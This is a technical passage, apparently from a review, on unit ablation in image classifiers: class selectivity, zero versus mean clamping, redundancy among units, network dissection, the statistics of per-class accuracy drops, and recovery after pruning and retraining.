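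Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity as part of a larger study of why some networks generalize to new images. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the researchers removed more units in random order. Batch normalization made networks much more robust to such removals. Because it also makes units less selective, the researchers suggested that selectivity may even be harmful. But batch normalization changes many other things about training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selectivity.

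They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. In a theoretical model by Dravid and colleagues, a network devotes single neurons to the features that reduce its loss the most and mixes less useful features together, so the cleanest neurons represent the most important features. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Morcos and colleagues, because a neuron that cleanly detects fur can still have low class selectivity.

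### How an average can hide the loss of a class

Morcos and colleagues measured damage as the average loss over all test images and did not break it down by class. This biases the comparison against selective units. A unit with a selectivity of 1 has zero activity for every image outside its class, so clamping it to zero changes nothing for those images. On ImageNet, removing it can affect only the one test image in a thousand that belongs to its class.

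The following network has 100 classes with equal numbers of test images.

**Invented example 5: rise in loss after ablating each of two units**

| | Selective unit | Unselective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 1 (ladybugs) | 0 |
| Rise in loss for ladybugs | 3 | 0.05 |
| Rise in loss for each other class | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rise in overall loss | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Removing the unselective unit raises the overall loss more, but removing the selective one does 60 times as much damage to the classification of ladybugs. A rise of 3 in the loss means that the probability of the correct answer falls to about a twentieth of its earlier value.

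The disadvantage is smaller when units are only partly selective or when there are fewer classes. But even on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a weak or negative correlation shows only that the network's average performance doesn't depend especially on its selective units. Each class may still depend on the units that prefer it, so Zhou and colleagues responded to this study by measuring accuracy on individual classes.

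### Clamping to zero or to the mean

An ablation should make a unit's activity independent of the image, which fixing it at any constant value would do. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's mean over the training images, calculated separately for each position in the feature map. Fixing activity at the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero throughout.

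This is surprising, because clamping a unit to its mean minimizes the average squared change in its activity. A possible explanation comes from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), which proposes that neurons rest at a default value, usually zero, and depart from it when a feature they detect is present. Clamping a neuron to any constant removes its information, but a constant far from the default also adds noise. Suppose a unit has an activity of 5 for a tenth of all images and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes, so clamping it to the mean changes the next layer's input for every image. Clamping it to zero changes that input for only a tenth of them.

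Researchers who study transformers generally consider setting a component's output to zero harsher than replacing it with its mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes this to the shared stream of activity that all components of a transformer read from and write to. Setting one component's output to zero also removes the part it contributes on every input, which can push later components outside the range they encountered in training. The mean preserves that part. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value for a model and reran their main experiments with the mean. They also list other options, such as copying in the activity from a different input or choosing the constant that does the least damage.

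The choice between zero and the mean especially affects tests of class selectivity. Setting a perfectly selective unit to zero leaves its output unchanged for all other classes, so any damage is limited to its own class. Setting it to its mean would slightly disturb how the network processes images of every class.

### Units that can stand in for each other

Removing a unit may also do little harm because other units in its layer are redundant with it. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured this redundancy in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*. For each unit, they estimated how much information its activity carries about the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They also estimated how much of the variation in its input the unit captures and how much it overlaps with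 other units in its layer.

Before training, the units that captured the most input also carried the most information about the margin, with a correlation of about 0.7 in two of the networks. After training, the average correlation within layers across all three networks was close to zero. A unit's information about the margin was then a poor guide to whether the network could do without it. Pruning rules based on input capture and overlap preserved more accuracy than rules based on information about the margin, by 6.6 to 10.1 points averaged over a range of network sizes. A pilot with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design, on 100 ImageNet classes gave the same ordering in all three training runs.

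They also removed 2,720 units one at a time and tried replacing each one's activity with an estimate calculated from eight of its peers. When removing a unit did more than trivial damage, the substitute helped in 84.3% of cases and typically undid about two thirds of the damage. The peers therefore contained much of the missing information. But the researchers calculated the substitute themselves, so the experiment does not show that the network would use the peers this way on its own.

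They again averaged damage over all classes. Their measure of relevance has a similar limitation, because a unit that raises the margin for ladybugs and has no effect on the other 99 classes would correlate only weakly with the margin over all images.

### Training networks to have less selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can't reveal whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added selectivity to the loss itself:

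loss = −log(probability of the correct class) − α × μ

Here μ is the network's mean selectivity. The researchers averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective. The sign of α determines whether training favors more selective units (positive) or less selective ones (negative), and its size determines how strongly. With α at −1, for example, a network whose mean selectivity is 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss.

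They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting. Tiny ImageNet, used for ResNet18, has 200 classes of small images.

**Effect of reducing class selectivity, from Leavitt and Morcos**

| Network | Images | Selectivity divided by | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | No change |
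| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy began to drop only when its mean selectivity fell below about 0.10, from a normal level of 0.35. Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Even the weakest pressure to raise it significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5. This asymmetry makes it unlikely that an extra term in the loss is harmful simply because it competes with the classification task.

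A network could satisfy the penalty without becoming less selective by spreading each preference over a mixture of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the set of mixtures with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity had not merely moved from single units into mixtures. In the last two, the maximum hardly changed. The units there had become less selective, but mixtures of them could still be about as selective as before. The index misses units that are silent for a single class, but the search could in principle detect them, because a mixture can reverse a unit's sign.

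Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" here means that a network must learn selective units to perform well, not that a trained network needs the ones it has. A network trained without the penalty might depend heavily on its ladybug unit even if another network, trained with the penalty, recognizes ladybugs without one. The study also reports only overall accuracy, so accuracy on some classes could have fallen despite the two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet.

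### Selectivity in the first epoch

If networks can do without selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated this by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, and calculating the selectivity of its units after each epoch. They call the network's four groups of blocks modules.

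Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last module. The researchers describe the selective units that remain in the early and middle modules as vestiges of this first phase.

To test whether the early peak matters, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules with α at −20, far stronger than the levels that had damaged networks in the earlier study. Applying the penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate. When they introduced it after five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained normally. Introducing it after one epoch was also nearly harmless, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. With α at −1, the timing made little difference.

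The late penalty is good evidence that early and middle layers can do without most of their selectivity once training is under way. The evidence that they need it at the start is weaker, because a penalty of this size, applied to a network that has learned nothing yet, might disrupt training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Strongly encouraging selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network much worse. Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but general disruption would produce the same result. The damage from the early penalty was partly reversible. If they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs.

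The researchers explain the early peak by proposing that the network starts out almost linear, so activity in early layers closely resembles activity in late ones. Late layers could then rely on crude class signals from early layers as a shortcut. The resemblance was high in the first epochs and fell afterwards, but the researchers present the shortcut as speculation.

### Informative units that the network hardly uses

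Probes tend to pick out selective units, which makes it harder to explain why removing those units has only a weak effect. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing and ablation on the same groups of units in four networks trained on ImageNet, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

For each class and layer, they measured every unit's overall level of activity and its selectivity, defined here as its mean activity for the class minus its mean activity for other classes. They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four by activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group to recognize the class. Separately, they set all the units in the group to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all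 1,000 classes.

Probes did best with groups of units that were either much more active or much less active for the class than for others. Removing the less active groups had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Among the more active groups, removing the most active one impaired this ability the most, usually far more than removing its neighbors. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, removing additional groups also impaired identification.

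There are two reasons why a probe can single out units whose removal has little effect. First, a probe can identify photos of juncos (a kind of small bird) from a unit that is inactive for juncos and active for everything else. But the unit's activity on a junco photo is already zero, so an ablation that sets it to zero changes nothing. To test whether the network relies on this inactivity, researchers would have to switch the unit on for juncos. Second, a probe learns its own weights and can amplify a weak signal. If a unit has an activity of 0.1 for juncos and 0 for everything else, a probe can multiply it by 100, while the network itself may pass on very little of it.

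The second reason may also help explain the low correlations that Morcos and colleagues found. Their index would give this weakly active unit a perfect score of 1. Hayne and colleagues also attribute the low correlations to the omission of activity, arguing that selectivity alone does not distinguish units with strong effects from units with weak ones.

Their two measures are not independent, however. When activities can't be negative, the difference between a unit's two means can be large only if at least one of the means is large. The most active group in the top strip therefore probably also contains the units with the largest differences, so some of the apparent effect of activity may be an effect of selectivity.

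### Differences between early and late layers

Selective units seem to matter most near the output. Ranadive and colleagues removed units from modules of a fully trained ResNet-50, either at random or starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, removing the most selective units first reduced accuracy more slowly than random removal. In the last module, it reduced accuracy faster, and it did so throughout training. Removing selective units from the earlier modules did more harm during the early peak than later in training, but still less than random removal.

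Tests of overall accuracy put selective units at a disadvantage, which could account for some of the result in the earlier modules. The result in the last module is more convincing because selective units mattered more there despite this disadvantage. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in late layers, but they removed one unit at a time, which leaves any duplicates in place. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity also appeared unimportant when single units were removed but beneficial when groups were removed.

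Melander and colleagues removed the units in ResNet-50 that contributed most to a chosen class, and compared the accuracy lost on that class with the accuracy lost on a random other class. The removals became sharply more effective between blocks 6 and 7. The method could also target broader categories of related classes. It worked less well in a vision transformer.

These trends concern selective units in general and do not show that different classes depend on different layers. Hayne and colleagues come closer to showing this by measuring the damage to each class in each layer of AlexNet. For bookcases, the most damaging group of units to remove was in the third convolutional layer, and removing it lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places on average. For juncos, the most damaging group was in the last hidden layer, and the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer. The two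 classes therefore differ in where damage is greatest as well as in how easily they are damaged.

These are still only two of 50 classes, with about 50 images each. The groups also contain more units in some layers than in others, although this applies to both classes equally. A fall in rank is also not the same as a loss of accuracy, because falling from first to second makes the answer wrong, while an answer that falls from 300th to 600th was already wrong. A few photos with very large falls could therefore determine which layer appears to matter most for bookcases.

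## Removing single units and small sets from scene classifiers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether individual classes depend on single units. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 each on ImageNet and on Places, then removed units one at a time.

One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the Places version of AlexNet, responds most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. These two classes account for about half of the overall loss, because their combined 38-point drop, averaged over all 365 classes, is about 0.1 points.

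Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered performance on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt performance on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet version, a unit for trade signs on a white background mattered for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes have little in common except lettering, so the unit seems to represent a visual feature that the classifier uses for several classes. Each removal slightly improved performance on a few classes with no meaningful connection to the unit.

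In every convolutional layer tested in the Places network, removing a single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. In conv5, however, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

In the Places AlexNet, removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The finding of Morcos and colleagues about selective units therefore holds only for overall accuracy. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both drops.

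Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would be hurt most by removing each unit. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starts, fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three copies, and tested it on the other two. The classifier named the correct class for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for each class, 38.3% when given correlations between the unit's activity and the class probabilities, and 38.7% when given a measure of which visual concepts the unit matches. With 256 units in each of the two test networks, the best and worst results differ by three units. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. Always naming the class that is most often the worst affected would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy.

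To see how groups of units support a class, the researchers removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, class accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect on accuracy.

### How much of the largest drop is chance

The largest of 365 class accuracy drops overstates the damage because it is selected for being the largest, partly by chance. Suppose removing a unit affects every class equally, changing whether the network is right on a share q of the images and correcting as many answers as it makes wrong. With n test images per class, the measured drops will still vary by chance from class to class, with a standard deviation of about √(q/n). If q is 4% and n is 200, that is 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such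 drops will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, or 4 points.

The table below repeats this calculation for other cases. Zhou and colleagues reported 200 validation images per class for Places, and Bau and colleagues later reported 100. The two values of q are assumptions because neither paper reports how many answers changed.

**Largest class accuracy drop to expect from chance alone, in points**

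| Test set | Images per class | If 4% of answers change | If 10% of answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, 365 classes | 200 | 4 | 7 |
| Places, 365 classes | 100 | 6 | 9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 50 | 9 | 14 |

Chance can't explain the 50-point drop in accuracy for waterfalls or the 23-point drop for youth hostels, even though these are striking examples from hundreds of units. The claim that, for more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points is less secure. If the test set had only 100 images per class and removing a typical unit changed 10% of answers, doing so would lower accuracy on some class by nearly 10 points by chance, even if the unit mattered no more to that class than to any other.

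The greedy removals have a similar problem. At each step the researchers picked the most harmful of about 250 units, and they don't describe using separate images to choose the units and to measure the harm. With 200 images and 4% of answers changing, the unit that looked most harmful would appear to lower accuracy by about 4 points by chance at every step, so a good part of the 28 points could be due to selection. The random sequences can't correct for this, because the researchers didn't choose those units for the harm they caused.

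Zhou and colleagues included a control that bears on the problem. They treated the activities of all the units in a layer as the coordinates of a point and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. They then set one of the new coordinates to zero, which removed one random mixture instead of one unit. Rotating the axes and rotating them back without removing anything leaves the network's answers unchanged. They sorted the mixtures by the largest accuracy drop each removal caused in any class and compared the resulting curve with the one for single units. In conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of blocks in ResNet18, removing single units caused larger drops in the most affected classes than removing random mixtures did.

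The comparison with random directions largely answers the objection about taking a maximum. Both curves use the same number of directions, classes and images, so picking the worst class inflates both. A rotation also preserves the layer's total squared activity, so an average random direction carries as much activity as an average unit. But removing units lowered overall accuracy slightly more than removing random directions did. If it also changed more answers, chance alone would produce somewhat larger maximum drops. The control also applies to whole curves, so it can't confirm the drop for any particular unit. A more direct check would be to identify the worst-hit class on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half.

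The comparison with random directions is also a weak test. It shows that units are more specialized than arbitrary mixtures of units, but a mixture chosen to represent a class, like Flovik's "church" feature, might be more specific to that class than any single unit.

### Training methods that spread a class out

How much a class depends on single units varies with the training method. Adding batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet left its overall accuracy about the same, but reduced the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a unit in every layer. Dropping out half the units in conv5 during training reduced the largest drops in that layer much more, but lowered overall accuracy by 2%. The drops became larger in the preceding layer, conv4, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as compensation.

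Smaller accuracy drops in networks trained with dropout could mean that training spread the information about a class over many units, or that it produced several copies of the same specialized unit. Gale and colleagues found signs of copying under heavy dropout in their 2018 experiments. Copying is less likely here, because copies of a bed unit would still match beds, but dropout greatly reduced the number of conv5 units that matched a recognizable visual concept.

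### Network dissection

The method for deciding whether a unit matches a visual concept comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Network Dissection* (2017). It treats each unit as if its job were to mark the area of an image that contains, say, a bed, and measures how well it does so. The researchers find the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only a small share of positions across all images, and call the positions above that level its active area. They compare this with the area that people have labeled as the concept:

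overlap score = area that is both active and labeled / area that is active, labeled or both

The score is 0 if the two areas don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts a unit as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that few units pass it even in the network that scored best. The criticism is fair for small objects. If a unit is active over 1% of all positions and beds also cover 1%, a score of 0.04 means that about 8% of the unit's active area lies on beds. That is eight times what chance would give, but 92% of the area is elsewhere. For large things, the threshold is demanding. If sky covers 20% of all positions, a unit that is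 active over 1% and only ever on sky scores just 0.05. The 2017 papers used an active area of 0.5%, at which the same unit would score 0.025 and fail.

Bau and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, the scene classifier from their ski resort experiment, with an active area of 1%. They replaced the human labels with a second network that marks 1,825 concepts in any image. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts. The training images had only scene labels, such as "airfield" or "hangar".

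One unit that matched airplanes had an overlap score of 0.09. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, by labeling an image as an airplane when the unit's peak activity exceeded a fixed value. This was right 85.6% of the time on a balanced task, where chance is 50%. The unit would still make a poor airplane detector in practice, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, about 99 of every 100 images it flagged would show something else.

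Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, raise this objection against such units in general. They examined the unit with the highest overlap score for buses in a VGG-16 trained on Places. Its average activity was about ten times higher for buses than for other ImageNet images, but only 53% of the 60 images that activated it most were buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none of the top 60 images for the best bus unit were buses. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units tends to hurt the corresponding classes. They explain this by saying that a unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in one class than in others. This explanation fits everything Zhou and colleagues found, including the bed unit, since a feature that many bedrooms share would be enough to make the unit important for recognizing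 them.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

The overlap score doesn't show whether the network uses a unit, so Bau and colleagues followed it with ablations. For each scene class, they removed the units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell. They ranked the units on training images and ran the final tests on validation images, which avoids the selection problem in the greedy removals. For ski resorts, the top four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

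**Accuracy (%) after removing units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16**

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All except those 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Each figure for ski resorts is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognizes and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. This makes the losses look smaller than in the study by Zhou and colleagues. If a photo counts as recognized only when "ski resort" is the network's top answer, the intact network must reject nearly all other scenes, so its score of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units would reduce this share to about 28%, and removing 20 would reduce it to about 7%.

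Ski resorts are a typical case. When the researchers repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, on average, removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy on the class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. By this test, a set of 20 units, about 4% of the layer, is nearly necessary and sufficient for recognizing almost any class.

### Shared parts

These sets of 20 must overlap between classes, because a layer of 512 units has room for only 25 separate sets and the network has 365 classes. On average, each unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes.

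The all-class accuracies also show that the 20 units for ski resorts are shared with other classes. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points. Ski resorts could account for at most 0.27 points of that, even if the network went from recognizing all of them to none, so most of the loss fell on other classes. Keeping only the 20 units left an accuracy of 2.1%, equivalent to getting nearly eight classes entirely right, and ski resorts can be only one of those. The others might be scenes with snow, mountains or trees, but the paper doesn't list them.

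Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a visual concept ranked among the four most important for many classes. Units that were important to one class or to none matched concepts less well. This is evidence against the network keeping each class in a place of its own, because one would then expect the clearest units to be important to only one class. The clear units detect things like snow and trees, and the network recognizes a ski resort by its particular combination of such features.

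An experiment with adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make a network mislabel it, supports this. The researchers altered a photo of a ski resort so that the network labeled it "bedroom". The change reduced the activity of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and made units for beds, sofas and people's heads respond where there were none. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak activity changed most were those that the ablations had identified as important for the original class or the false one. The attack could change the activity of any units, so this result checks the ranking by a different method.

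All of these sets, however, come from a single layer. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so removing units there can block information that earlier layers also hold. The 20 units are "sufficient" only in a limited sense, since they depend on the 12 intact convolutional layers before them. The experiment therefore can't show that the network holds ski resorts in the last convolutional layer rather than in others.

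A set of units can also extend over several layers. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network, trained without labels, that had face-selective units in many layers. Silencing these units harmed recognition most for images that normally activated them strongly. This relationship was about as strong after silencing only the units in the sixth layer (a correlation of −0.60) as after silencing all of them (−0.61). Silencing only those in the first five layers also greatly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces. The face units in different layers therefore seem to be successive stages of one pathway, and a test on any one layer would find only part of it.

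### Tests on newer networks

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, repeated the removal of single units on AlexNet and ResNet-50. In their most dramatic example, removing one unit reduced accuracy on guacamole by 84%. An automatic method had described this unit as responding to "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado". The drop is far larger than chance would produce, but the description is weaker evidence than it seems. The method chose it from a list that a language model had written by describing the ImageNet classes, so it was likely to resemble a class name whatever the unit detected.

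Targeting larger sets of units also works in residual networks, as in the ResNet-50 removals by Melander and colleagues. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making ResNet-18 forget a class. It finds the units in the last block that respond most to images of the class, weakens their incoming and outgoing weights, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.2% to 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes fell by less than one point. Each round mostly targets new units, so the final set may be much larger than the 20 in VGG-16.

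The separation is less clean in vision transformers. Muizz and colleagues found that weakening a transformer's most active units barely reduced its ability to recognize the class. To remove the class, they had to choose units by their estimated contribution to the class score, and even then accuracy on the other classes was 6.5 points lower than in a network retrained without the class.

One reason is that a shared stream of activity carries information past each of a transformer's blocks. Melander and colleagues report that removing the whole attention or fully connected step from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, so no set of units within such a step can be necessary for most classes. Removing units from the shared stream had a stronger effect. When the researchers chose units by contribution, the effect became more specific to the target class in later layers. When they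 chose the most active units instead, removals in the second half of the network hurt other classes more than the target.

Related classes also lose accuracy together in transformers. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) removed units until accuracy on one group of CIFAR images had fallen by a chosen amount. Accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together, as did accuracy on insects and other invertebrates. Removing the units for one group could lower accuracy on a second group more than removing the second group's units lowered accuracy on the first. Removals were also much less selective when the target drop was 80% instead of 50%.

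Even a clean removal may leave information about a class in the network. After Muizz and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on a class to zero, a linear probe on the last layer before the output could still tell its images from those of other classes. Given one image of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly at least 98% of the time. Training the network briefly on a handful of images restored much of its ability to recognize the class. Blocking the class's output unit, which changes nothing in the hidden layers, matched a retrained network about as well as the researchers' method did.

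## Ablating layers and measuring the damage class by class

To find out whether a class depends on one layer more than on others, researchers have to ablate every layer in turn and measure accuracy on each class. Two studies of image classifiers led by Richard Meyes come close to this. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed single units, pairs of units and groups of filters. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed half of each layer and concluded that classes are "localized either in specific layers or groups of neurons".

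### Single units and pairs in a small digit network

The 2019 study began with a tiny handwritten-digit classifier with two fully connected hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Removing unit 12 from the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on four of the digits by more than 80 points. Removing unit 19 from the same layer mainly lowered accuracy on the digit 1.

Removing unit 12 hurt some digits much more than others. The ten digits are about equally common in the test set, so an overall drop of 44.5 points means their individual drops add up to about 445. The four worst-hit digits account for at least 320 of those points, so the other six lost at most 21 each on average.

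Differences in how fragile the digits are can't explain the contrast between the two units. If the two removals differed only in severity, the digits that collapsed without unit 12 would also be the most damaged without unit 19. At least three of those four digits are not the 1, and each lost over 80 of a possible 100 points. Without unit 19, those three should therefore have lost at least four fifths as much as the 1 did. Instead, the damage fell mainly on the 1.

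Class accuracy doesn't count false alarms, though, so a digit could keep its accuracy because the damaged network now gives that answer too often. The network is also small, which exaggerates the effect of removing a single unit. Each unit makes up 5% of the first layer. In the larger Places AlexNet, removing one convolutional unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The researchers then removed units in pairs, which exposed redundancy that single removals had missed. A simple way to measure it, using the class accuracy drop D, is

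extra damage = D(both units) − D(first unit) − D(second unit)

The extra damage is large if either unit can replace the other, because the classifier then gets worse at the class only when both are removed. It is negative if the classifier needs both units in sequence, because once one is removed, removing the other does no further harm.

If removing two units together does extra damage, that doesn't prove they hold the same information. In invented example 3, the classroom photo lost its label only when both the table unit and the blackboard unit were removed, but tables and blackboards are different clues.

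Finally, the researchers trained the same design 20 times. Some digits were again spread more unevenly over the units than others, but the most uneven digits differed from network to network. If the shape of the 1 made networks concentrate it in a single unit, the 1 should be among the most uneven digits in most of the 20 networks. The result suggests that chance in training largely determines which digits a small network concentrates in a few units.

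The 2019 study also found, according to a later summary by Meyes and colleagues, that a unit's importance depends less on the size of its weights than on how much the distribution of its incoming weights changed during training. But in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, the size of a unit's weights did predict the damage from ablating it.

### Groups of similar filters in VGG-19

Testing every pair of units is feasible in a network with 30 hidden units, which has 435 pairs. A convolutional layer with 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all would still miss any information held in three places. For VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the researchers therefore grouped similar filters and removed the groups layer by layer. If several filters detect the same pattern, the layer can still detect it after losing one of them, but not after losing the whole group.

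The study identifies layers 33 and 46 as the two most important. VGG-19 has only 16 convolutional layers, so these numbers are apparently positions in a software list that also counts other processing steps. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* supports this reading. In its version of VGG-19 with batch normalization, positions are counted from zero, and each convolution takes up three positions and each pooling step one, so position 33 is the 11th convolutional layer and position 46 is the 15th. In the version without batch normalization, position 33 is not a convolution, and the list ends at 36, so there is no position 46.

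Both important layers are therefore in the second half of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that VGG networks can do without what their late layers have learned, which seems to conflict with this result. But they reset whole layers instead of removing filters, and they used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet.

The classes that matter for localization are those that depart from the average, and the study gives class 50 (the American alligator, in the usual numbering from zero) as an example. The relative importance of the layers for this class differed from the pattern for all classes together. Comparing a class with the average removes the layer's overall effect, but not the effect of a class being fragile whichever layer is ablated.

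A single example out of 1,000 classes is weak evidence when each class has only 50 validation images. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on 10% of the images and affects all classes equally. By the formula in the previous section, the measured drops will still vary between classes with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With 16 layers and 1,000 classes there are 16,000 drops, and the most extreme will typically be about 18 points from the average by chance. A convincing exception would have to be larger than that or reappear on new images.

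### What recovery after retraining implies

The damaged VGG-19 recovered within one epoch of retraining. Other parts of the network may still have had the same information, in which case the removed filters held nothing essential, or the network may have lost the information and learned it again. One epoch on ImageNet is short compared with the original training, but it still provides over a million labeled images.

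Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, argue that pruned networks recover by relearning. They removed filters from VGG-16, which was 69.9% accurate on ImageNet, working backwards from the deepest layer they pruned and retraining for an epoch after each layer. They then retrained the whole network on a tenth of the training images. With half of the filters removed from each of 11 layers, accuracy recovered to 56.9% when they chose the filters at random, and to between 54.3% and 59.3% when they used six methods of choosing unimportant filters. Networks pruned by almost any method, including random choice, reached their best accuracy within two epochs of the final retraining.

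Carefully selecting which filters to remove had no clear advantage, which suggests that recovery didn't depend on sparing the important ones. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to plasticity, the network's ability to adapt its remaining filters to new roles.

They also varied which layers they retrained after removing half of the filters.

**Accuracy of VGG-16 after removing half of the filters and retraining**

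| Layers retrained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All layers | 67 |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.2 |
| Only the pruned layer and its neighbors | 57.9 |
| Fully connected layers only | 8 |

The last row is the most informative about redundancy. If the surviving filters had still passed on enough information to tell the classes apart, the fully connected layers might have learned to use it in its new form. They could not, so most of the recovery came from changes in the filters. But the damage had accumulated over many layers, so the result may not apply to a network with one damaged layer, like the VGG-19 in the 2019 study.

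In another experiment, they selected 52 ImageNet classes and ranked filters by their importance to those classes, using the gradient of the loss on images from them. They then removed half of the filters and retrained the network on only those classes. Accuracy was 79.5% when they kept the highest-ranked filters and 82.0% when they kept a random selection. A retrained network can therefore recognize a set of classes without the filters that mattered most to them, though it may have depended on those filters before retraining.

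The immediate drop in accuracy after ablation therefore measures what the trained network was using, and recovery measures what it can relearn. A network could hold all its information about ladybugs in one unit, lose that unit, and still learn to recognize ladybugs again with other units.

A network that easily relearns a class it was made to forget may have kept traces of that class, or it may be using features it learned from other classes. For example, a network that had never seen a ladybug could still learn the class quickly if it could already detect beetles and red spots. To distinguish these possibilities, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, took networks that other methods had made to forget a class and compared each with a control trained from the start without that class. Several forgetting methods left the class easy to recover, but only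 some left it easier to recover than in the control. The same comparison for VGG-19, class by class, would show whether its recovery drew on redundant copies.

### Half of each layer in three small networks

For *Under the Hood*, Meyes and colleagues trained three copies of their digit network, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained one on MNIST digits, one on Kuzushiji-MNIST (ten handwritten characters from old Japanese texts; 95.3% accuracy), and one on Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing; 91.2% accuracy). They tested each copy on 9,984 images, about 1,000 per class.

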